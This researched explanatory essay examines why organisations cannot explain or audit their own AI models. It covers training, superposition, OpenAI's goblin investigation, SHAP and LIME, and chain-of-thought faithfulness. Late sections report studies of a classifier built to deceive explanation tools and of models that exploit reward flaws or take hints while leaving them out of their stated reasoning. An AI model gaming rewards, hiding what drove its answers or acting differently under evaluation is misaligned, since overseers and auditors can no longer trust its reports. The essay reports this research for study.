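# Internal opacity: can organisations explain and audit their own AI models?

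## What is internal opacity, and how does it differ from external opacity?

Internal opacity occurs when an organisation's own staff cannot reliably explain or audit the behaviour of an AI model that they build or use. External opacity occurs when people outside the organisation cannot see how the model works or how the organisation uses it, whether or not anyone inside can. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with an AI model might refuse an applicant and respond with a form letter when she asks why. The applicant faces external opacity because she cannot see how the bank reached its decision. If she complains, the data scientist who maintains the model may be able to see her details and her low score, but not which details lowered the score or what change would have raised it. The bank then has a problem of internal opacity, even if it wants to be open with her.

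Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, makes nearly the same distinction, with nearly the same example, a refused credit card. He calls the opacity "shallow" if the bank could find out the reasons but doesn't pass them on, and "standard" if the experts don't know the reasons either. He adds a third kind, "deep" opacity, which the experts could not remove however hard they tried.

### Four combinations

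What insiders know and what they tell outsiders can vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | The organisation tells outsiders what it knows | The organisation keeps it back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can explain the model | A lender scores applicants on a short points table and prints the table on its website | A vendor sells a simple risk score and treats the formula as a trade secret |
| Staff cannot explain the model | A developer publishes a large model whose behaviour its own engineers cannot account for | A bank refuses loans on the output of a model that puzzles its own staff, and gives no reasons |

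COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, belongs in the top right. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, describes the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison, citing his COMPAS score among the reasons. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the software had reached the score, because its maker treats the algorithm as a trade secret. The company itself probably understood how the software worked. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes COMPAS as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess, given access. Open-source models can belong in the bottom left. IBM's *What is black box AI?* notes that anyone can read their code, but users still cannot interpret what happens within each layer when the model runs.

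Disclosure can move a case from the right-hand column to the left, but not from the bottom row to the top, because an organisation can only hand over what it has. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that its programmers could not explain. A court could have ordered the programmers to hand over every file, but the recipients would have been no more able to explain the strategies. Chesterman concludes that court orders can deal with trade secrets, and expert witnesses with ordinary complexity. For systems that nobody can explain, he thinks the law may need to develop new forms of explanation, accept that there is none, or keep some decisions away from machines. Rost similarly argues that forced disclosure would address the opacity of COMPAS, but that full access to weights and training logs does not settle how to interpret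 recent models that behave differently under evaluation. He also offers a broader hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone, that opacity changes in kind as models grow more capable.

Who counts as an insider depends on the organisation, though. A bank that buys its model from a technology company is an outsider to that company. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a report in which Citigroup complains that most developers do not disclose their training data, which "forces users of generative AI to blindly trust their claims". The developer's external opacity becomes the bank's internal opacity. This seems to be common. In a survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), 46% of firms said they had only a partial understanding of the AI they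 used, largely because of third-party models, and 34% said they had a complete one. These are self-assessments, so some firms may have overrated their understanding. Developers can reduce this part of the problem by disclosing more, but they can't disclose what their own engineers don't know.

### How a model comes about, and who looks after it

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, data passes from an input layer through hidden layers to an output layer, and the weights set how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next.

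Training sets the weights. The developer starts with roughly random values, feeds in examples, and measures how far each output is from the desired one. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a loan model, the examples might be past borrowers, and the desired output is whether each one repaid. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the desired output is the next fragment. After enough repetitions the model does its job, but nobody has chosen any individual weight or written down what it is for.

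Developers usually then train a language model further by scoring its outputs, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This score, called a reward signal, can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic test such as whether a piece of code runs. Müller points out that this sort of feedback can give a game-playing system a broad target (win the game) without marking any particular move as right or wrong. Likewise, the developer of a language model knows what it rewarded, but not necessarily how the model came to earn the reward.

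A system prompt, by contrast, consists of standing instructions in ordinary language, such as "answer only questions about mortgages", that the model receives before the user's request. It does not change the weights, and a firm can rewrite it in an afternoon. Two products with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently, and explaining a chatbot's answer later requires the prompt as well as the model.

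The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that uses it in a product or a decision. A bank that trains and uses its own loan model is both, while one that buys the model is only a deployer. Inside the organisation, the model owner is the person or unit responsible for a model in use. A validator tests whether the model is fit for its purpose, and should not be one of the people who built it. Above them all, the board of directors decides how much risk the organisation will take and answers for the result, relying mostly on summaries that other people write.

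People with these titles do not necessarily understand the model. Thomson Reuters warns financial institutions that model owners often cannot fully explain or predict what an AI model infers. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, says firms find it hard to explain a loan approval to internal oversight bodies, as well as to customers and regulators.

### Explaining and auditing

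An organisation may be able to explain a model's outputs but not audit the model, or the reverse. Explaining an output means stating what caused it, in a way that predicts what would change it. "The score was low because of two missed payments" is an explanation only if removing the missed payments would raise the score, however plausible it sounds. Auditing a model means checking it, and the records about it, against a stated standard, such as that the model wrongly refuse no more than one good applicant in twenty, or that the bank keep every application for six years.

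An auditor can count a system's mistakes without knowing what causes them. The law professor Ignacio Cofone writes in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026) that engineers often cannot say exactly why an input produced an output, but can still report which data they fed in, how often the system errs and what tests they ran on it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, build on this by proposing a legal test based on a system's error profile, meaning how its error rates are distributed across groups of people. If the profile were badly lopsided, the organisation would be presumed to owe more disclosure unless it could justify the pattern.

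Cofone's main case is nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one in 500 patients appealed a denial, and about nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. Because the patients who appealed were so few and probably unusual, the reversal rate doesn't give the error rate for everyone else, but it is more than enough to justify a closer look. The company could have calculated all these figures from its own records without knowing how the tool worked. Knowing how it worked would not have been enough anyway. Reporters at the news outlet STAT found that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the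 prediction, which examining the algorithm would not have revealed.

Doboszewski and Elder argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) that astronomers can show a machine-learning method to be reliable without understanding its inner workings, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. A lender that counts repayments has only part of such a check, because it learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have.

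The opposite failure, where everyone understands the mechanism but nobody can trace a decision, can occur without machine learning. Suppose the bank scores applicants on a short points table, revises the table several times a year and discards the old versions. An engineer could explain how the table works but not know which version refused a particular applicant last March. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, imagine the reverse, a hospital model that flags abnormalities in chest X-rays. Not even its developers can interpret its internal logic, but the hospital's rules restrict what it may do alone and require a record of each diagnostic decision. An auditor could follow every patient's case from scan to diagnosis without finding out what in the image caused the model to flag it.

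### Burrell's three sources and Humphreys's definition

Much of the writing on opacity goes back to a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, which separates three sources of it. John Danaher's essay *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) sets them out with a remedy for each:

- Secrecy. A company or government conceals how a system works, to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming it. Lawmakers can change the secrecy laws or appoint auditors to look on the public's behalf.
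- Lack of technical skill. Reading code is a specialist's job, so publishing the code leaves most people no wiser. Education would help, and so would journalists who can translate.
- The mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. A model that has adjusted itself to billions or even trillions of examples, with thousands of properties or more, need not follow any rule that a person could state. Danaher sees no remedy here except designing the system differently.

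*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is more optimistic, arguing that equipping systems to give explanations can address both the mismatch and a lack of skill. Whether such explanations are any good is an empirical question.

Burrell starts from the person being classified, which Müller calls a special case. Inside an organisation, secrecy mostly stops being a cause of opacity, except where a vendor keeps secrets from its customer. Lack of skill remains a cause, because a board member may read code no better than a loan applicant does. The mismatch between how models compute and how people reason also remains, and it affects even the best engineer. Burrell's list does not cover a bank that once understood its model but has lost the documentation.

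Burrell never defines opacity itself, as the philosopher Eric Schliesser complains in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*. Schliesser reads the mismatch as a variant of an older idea from Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations as a philosopher of science. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* gives Humphreys's 2009 definition in full. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

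This definition makes opacity relative to a person and to a time, which matters for organisations. Whether a bank understands its model depends on whom you ask, since the data scientist may understand it fully, the model owner partly, and the board not at all. The answer can also change over time. If the only engineer who knew why the bank dropped a variable leaves, the model becomes more opaque to the bank even though its weights have not changed.

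The definition is also very strict, since hardly anybody knows *all* the relevant elements of anything complicated. It depends mostly on what counts as "relevant", and Greif observes that this varies with people's interests and that there is often no universal standard. For example, a validator needs to know where the model fails, while an engineer fixing it needs to know why. Essential opacity is even harder to define. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates systems that no human, user or developer, could understand even in principle from systems that a competent person could follow in principle but that have too many connections for anyone to work through. The distinction makes no practical difference to a bank that has to answer a complaint within days.

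The terminology is not settled, and Greif finds no agreed definition of epistemic opacity in AI. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish deliberate from technical opacity, which roughly correspond to external and internal opacity, but their technical category excludes opacity caused by lost files or poor communication. "Internal" and "external" also have another use, unrelated to who belongs to the organisation. Doboszewski and Elder note that the philosopher Emily Sullivan ties internal opacity to whether claims about what a model would do under other circumstances capture how it really works, and external opacity to external validity, roughly whether the model's results hold for the world outside it.

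### Three causes of internal opacity

Staff can fail to explain or audit their own model for three reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

The mechanism is unexplained when the bank has the model's weights and the applicant's data but nobody can say what produced the low score. *Unmitigated?* quotes a report in which Mastercard warns that inscrutable models "do not allow you to 'walk back' the logic they used". Someone has to study the model or replace it with a simpler one, because better record-keeping won't explain the score.

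Because records are missing, the bank cannot establish which version of the model ran, on what inputs, under which system prompt, or whether a member of staff overrode the result. Herrera and Calderón imagine a welfare agency in this position. An audit of its automated refusals finds unclear wording, missing documentation and no way to appeal, and the agency fixes all three without making its algorithm any less complex. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) likewise treats weak corporate governance as an obstacle to auditing that is separate from the model's complexity, and adds that such organisational failings obscure who is responsible for a harmful outcome.

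Internal opacity can arise when someone in the organisation knows about a problem with a model, but the person who has to decide or answer for the decision does not. The data scientist may have noticed months ago that the model marks down self-employed applicants with irregular incomes. She told her manager, who regarded it as a technical matter, and the validator put it in an appendix. Neither the board, which approved the model on a two-page summary, nor the clerk who wrote the form letter has heard of it.

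## Why can the people who trained a model not say why it behaves as it does?

If a bank buys a loan model that is a large neural network, even the developer's engineers usually can't explain why an applicant got a low score. They have the code, the training data and every weight, but nobody can find the reasons for the score by reading them.

### Why code, data and weights are not enough

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a behaviour to lines that somebody wrote. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers leave a tip because a programmer put the option there. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it produces one word and not another. Amodei quotes Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown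 more than they are built". Developers choose the network's design, the kind of data and the training procedure, much as a gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis, but they don't choose what grows. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research making the same comparison.

The code of a neural network mostly specifies how the computer applies the weights. The same code runs before training, when the model outputs nonsense, and afterwards, so it can't explain what the model has learned.

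The data doesn't determine the weights either, because many different sets of weights can fit the same data. Suppose a lender trains a tiny model with two inputs, the applicant's income and the average house price in her neighbourhood, both scaled from 0 to 1. The score is *a* × income + *b* × house price, and training sets the weights *a* and *b*. If the two inputs were always equal in the lender's past data, because richer borrowers lived in more expensive neighbourhoods, only the sum of the weights affects how well the model fits. If the best sum is 1, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 fit the data exactly as well as 0.3 and 0.7.

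The random starting values determine which pair of weights the lender gets. Since the two inputs are equal in the training data, the standard training procedure changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the gap between them stays the same. If *a* starts at 0.1 and *b* at −0.3, the gap is 0.4 and training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. Suppose a well-paid applicant from a poor neighbourhood has an income of 0.9 and a house price of 0.2. Her score is 0.69 under the first model and 0.41 under the second. With a pass mark of 0.5, she gets the loan only under the first model, although both models came from the same code and data and made the same errors in training.

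In this toy model, the lender can look at the two weights and see what happened. A large model has billions of weights, none of them labelled "income", and the effect of each depends on many others. An engineer can use them to recompute an output step by step, but she can't see from a list of several billion multiplications what would have changed the result. She can also change one detail of the input and rerun the model, which gives a partial explanation. But a long prompt allows far more changes than she could try, and what she finds for one applicant may not hold for the next.

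No step in the training procedure favours weights arranged in a way people can follow, and engineers cannot easily correct what a model is learning while it learns. In *intentional design*, Goodfire compares training to an open-loop control system, which does not use feedback to correct itself. Goodfire is a start-up that develops tools for steering training, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Still, its description fits the case of OpenAI's goblins, discussed below, fairly well.

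### Concepts spread over many units

Engineers could still hope to explain a model by working out what each unit, or neuron, does. This went fairly well at first with image models. Amodei recounts that researchers found a neuron that detected cars, based partly on whether the wheel detectors below it were active. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found some neurons that stood for a single word or concept, but most responded to a mix of unrelated ones.

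Their explanation was superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so training gives each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons. Each neuron takes part in many patterns, much as one piano key belongs to many chords, so looking at a single neuron reveals very little. Anthropic later found ways to pick out the patterns, and identified more than 30 million in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, which would mean the researchers had found about 3% at most.

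Some researchers now think this picture is too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence, a circuit in an image model that seemed to store the concept of a car among neurons for dogs. Cammarata helped find the circuit in 2019, but he now says that no later part of the network retrieves the car concept from those neurons. He argues that a neuron that looks like a random mixture has usually branched out from one job into related ones. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

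In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He and his colleagues do not yet understand about 2–4% of neurons. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up with measurements on another Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also conclude that most neurons have one dominant function, though they concede that some have several meanings.

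Reactions to the essay were mixed. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

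Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons that somebody can briefly describe. Hilton's is a guess at how much of the whole computation anyone understands, and descriptions of individual neurons can leave most of that out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally stand for something related to it, which lends some support to Cammarata's figure. They also find that making the model get the fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. To explain one refused loan, an engineer would need to know which neurons together lowered the score, and by how much. To explain why the model refuses that sort of applicant, she would also need to know what in the training produced those neurons.

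### Where the goblins came from

The best-documented example of a developer tracing a model's habit back to its training comes from OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's language models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and how its staff found the cause.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched its GPT-5.1 model, though it says the pattern may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

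GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later, which led OpenAI to investigate again. This time the staff divided the mentions by the "personality" that users had selected for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference, but the parts OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

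The investigators suspected the training because the habit had grown from one model to the next. With help from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, they compared outputs from reward training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the playful Nerdy style stood out. Without OpenAI's knowledge, it had given higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that the investigators audited.

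This didn't explain the other third of the mentions, which appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But a model uses the same weights with or without the prompt, and nothing in the training procedure confines an adjustment to one setting, so making "goblin" more likely with the prompt can also make it more likely without it. When the investigators tracked both kinds of response during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each.

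OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes creature words more common in the model's outputs, developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for the model to imitate, and the imitation makes the words more common still. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5, the next model, found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

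The evidence for the reward's role is good, but the evidence for how the habit spread is weaker. Anything else that raised goblin mentions everywhere would also have produced a parallel rise, and OpenAI reports no training run in which it removed only the Nerdy reward. It also doesn't say how much the reused outputs contributed or why the reward gave creatures high scores.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees testing it in Codex noticed at once, and OpenAI suppressed the habit with a standing instruction instead of training it out. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction,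 which told the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted part of Codex's code online, where it appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI published its explanation later that week, on 29 April, and included a command that lets users remove the instruction.

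OpenAI needed several months and at least two investigations to explain its model's habit of using the word "goblin", and by then the next model had the habit too. The finding still counts as an explanation because it identifies something OpenAI could change in later training. But it explains only where the habit came from, and OpenAI reached it without describing how the weights produce the word.

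### Would the same method find a biased judgement?

The investigators had the advantage of being able to search for a word, divide ChatGPT's traffic by personality, and compare training outputs under each reward. Suppose a reward had instead made the model slightly harsher towards self-employed people when it writes credit assessments for a bank.

The bank could not find this habit by searching for a particular word, because a harsh assessment uses the same vocabulary as a fair one. Some self-employed applicants really are bad risks, so no single assessment would reveal the habit either. It would show up only in the totals. If the bank refused 22% of self-employed applicants and 20% of otherwise similar employees, it would need about 6,500 applications from each group to have a good (80%) chance of detecting the gap with the usual statistical test. It could get a clearer answer by submitting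 the same application twice with only the employment status changed. But someone would first have to suspect employment status, out of everything in the application. Users and staff kept coming across the goblins by accident, whereas an applicant who receives a slightly low score has no idea that it is low.

Dividing the traffic might not help either. OpenAI knew which personality had produced each response because personality was a setting in its own product. But the harshness would depend on a fact about the applicant, which the bank may have in its files and the developer probably doesn't. The developer has the training records that the bank would need to find the cause, so each could search all its own records without seeing the connection.

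The reward scores would be the most likely to survive, but they would be hard to use. OpenAI found the faulty reward by sorting outputs into those with creatures and those without, which a computer can do instantly. Here, a person or another model would have to judge whether each assessment was harsh or fair, and might share the bias. If the reward came from human raters who were wary of the self-employed, that judge might see nothing wrong. The bias would also be harder to remove, because a developer can't filter unfairness out of its training data with a list of forbidden words.

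A biased judgement may still be traceable. OpenAI says the goblin investigation gave it new tools for auditing behaviour, and these should help once somebody can define the trait to look for. But the case is a poor guide to how often developers succeed, because a company is much more likely to write about a harmless quirk it traced than about a quirk it couldn't trace or never noticed.

### What developers say about their own understanding

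Developers are open about how little they understand their models. Amodei wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and he thought they were right to be. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes research on the inside of models, said in late 2025 that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

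These admissions partly serve the interests of the people making them. In his essay, Amodei also argues for more spending on interpretability, for export controls on chips and against requiring companies to scan their models yet, and he hoped that being able to explain its models would give Anthropic a commercial advantage. Still, his admission fits OpenAI's experience with the goblins, and Hilton, who doesn't work for a developer, is gloomier than Amodei.

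Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to the point where it "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A developer could meet that goal without being able to explain the problems it detects.

Since then, two of the leading research teams have scaled back their goals, or at least changed them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Smith, Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025, reports that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards problems it could solve directly.

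People at AI companies sounded no more confident in autumn 2026. In early September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". He was writing about AI's effects on the world, so the quote should not be read as an admission about how models work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment (how well models stick to the goals that developers intend), addressed the problem more directly. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that auditing alignment "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

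Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to fully understand how models work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change: models have recently misbehaved in ways that someone has to investigate, and newer ones can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He doesn't say that full understanding is impossible.

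## Can staff rely on the explanations they get for a model's output?

Interpretability research is unfinished, but bank staff who have to answer a complaint can already get an explanation of a single output in three ways. They can run software that divides the score among the inputs (feature attribution), use the model's own account of its reasoning, or have someone inspect the model's internal activity. An explanation from any of these methods may be plausible without being *faithful*, which means reporting what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because people who believe it stop looking for the real reason.

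### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution suits models that take a fixed list of inputs, such as an applicant's income, debts and missed payments. The two best-known tools are LIME and SHAP.

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain a model's output for an applicant, LIME generates several thousand variations on the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the variations that most resemble the applicant, and the weights in that sum serve as the explanation. The method relies on the fact that even a crooked curve looks roughly straight close up. But the user has to decide how close to look, and because LIME picks its variations at random, two runs on the same applicant can rank the reasons differently.

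SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings when each player's worth depends on who else is playing. SHAP treats the inputs as the players. The winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for the applicant and its average prediction for some reference group. The contribution of input *i* is

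φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the reference group. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input *i* joins the set. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* if an analyst switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, in random order.

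For example, a model might use two inputs, low income and a missed payment, and predict a 10% risk of default for applicants with neither, 16% for those with only a low income, 22% for those with only a missed payment, and 40% for those with both. An analyst compares an applicant who has both with applicants who have neither. Adding low income first raises the risk by 6 points (from 10 to 16), and adding it second raises it by 18 (from 22 to 40), so its contribution is the average, 12 points. The missed payment adds 12 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, which averages 18. The two contributions add up to the 30 points between 10% and 40%.

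Now suppose the analyst compares the same applicant with a group in which 75% have missed a payment and nobody has a low income. The average risk in this group is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 22 = 19%. If everyone in it had a low income, the average would be 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 40 = 34%.

| | Reference group with neither problem | Reference group with 75% missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the group | 10% | 19% |
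| With the applicant's low income | 16% | 34% |
| With the applicant's missed payment | 22% | 22% |
| With both | 40% | 40% |
| **Contribution of low income** | **12 points** | **16.5 points** |
| **Contribution of the missed payment** | **18 points** | **4.5 points** |

The main reason given for an applicant's score can change from a missed payment to her income when she is compared with a different reference group, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Neither calculation contains a mistake. If most people in the group have missed a payment, hers does little to set her apart, so the explanation gives it little weight. But the person who writes the refusal letter may not know that there was a choice of group. Users of the SHAP software supply the reference group, often as a sample of the training data, so the reason the bank gives can depend on one line of a script.

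The contributions also don't show what would have got the applicant the loan. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Without the missed payment, her risk would be 16% and the bank would accept her. With a higher income and the same missed payment, it would be 22% and the bank would still refuse her. The second set of contributions ranks low income far above the missed payment, even though a higher income alone would not have got her the loan.

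### Testing the scores, and the people who read them

Researchers commonly test feature attribution by deletion. They replace the inputs that the tool ranks highest with ordinary values and check whether the prediction moves more than when they replace inputs at random. This catches bad explanations, but the tester has to choose the ordinary values, which brings back the problem of the reference group. Another test is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and check whether the explanations change. When Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to trained image models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, some popular methods went on highlighting nearly the same parts of each picture, which means the highlights depended little on what the models had learned.

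Another weakness of LIME and the usual versions of SHAP is that they run the model on people who don't exist. Mixing one person's age with another's work history can produce a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Using data on defendants whom COMPAS had scored, they built a classifier that decided by race for real people but used a harmless input when it detected an artificial person. The tools often reported the harmless input as the main reason. A bank's own data scientists have little motive to do this, but a vendor might have one, and even a model built in good faith can behave oddly on impossible applicants.

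Sound scores are useful only to staff who understand them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model and a data set in which the researchers had planted common faults, along with charts from SHAP and from a simpler kind of model. They also surveyed another 197 data scientists. Many participants trusted the charts too much, and some invented explanations for patterns that should have worried them. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The participants worked with such models professionally, so a model owner or board member would probably do no better.

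The tools also give conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, and found that the methods often differed on which inputs mattered most and even on whether an input had raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into this at work. People had no principled way to choose between the explanations, so they tended to go with a favourite method or the result that matched their intuition.

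Later work suggests that better charts or training would not be enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for models as flexible as neural networks, methods like SHAP, whose contributions always add up to the total, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a prediction would respond to a change in an input. Roughly, the contributions compare the applicant with a reference group that may be quite unlike her, and two models can produce the same comparison but respond in opposite ways to a small change in her circumstances. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but many ordinary loan models behave much more predictably than the ones in the proof.

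The same paper recommends deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For a refused applicant, staff can easily remove the missed payment, rerun the model and see whether she passes. They can then check any reason that SHAP suggests before putting it in a letter, which is especially important where the law entitles her to a reason. They still have to choose which changes to test, and to test some of them together.

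### Asking the model

This works less well for a language model that reads a whole application file. An exact SHAP calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets and twenty have about a million, but a thousand-word file has more than any computer could work through. Practical versions use only a sample of the subsets, and a score for each word isn't very informative anyway. So staff tend to ask the model why it recommended a refusal.

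When staff ask a model to explain a recommendation, its reply is new text that may not match the computation behind the recommendation. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, should be better evidence because the model uses it as input when producing the answer, though the answer might have been the same without it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into a step, that step probably wasn't producing the answer.

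Another test adds a known influence on the model's answer and checks whether the model mentions it. The best-known example is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was a note that the questioner had obtained it through unauthorised access. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch (the researchers corrected for random changes), so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint.

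Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41% and 19%. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, at about 2,060 tokens (words or fragments of words) against 1,440, so the models weren't omitting the hint for brevity. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

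Later models do better, though how much better depends on the measurement. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on twelve models with publicly available weights and found that they acknowledged the hint in about 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. But two ways of scoring the outputs gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Since the scoring method alone can shift the result by 13 points, a bank shouldn't choose one model over another because it scored a few points higher on a developer's test.

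A model's reasoning may also reveal influences that its final answer leaves out. For one model in *Lie to Me*, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of cases and the final answer in none. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the same gap. Some developers don't show customers the full chain of thought, partly to stop competitors from training on it, so a bank may see only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

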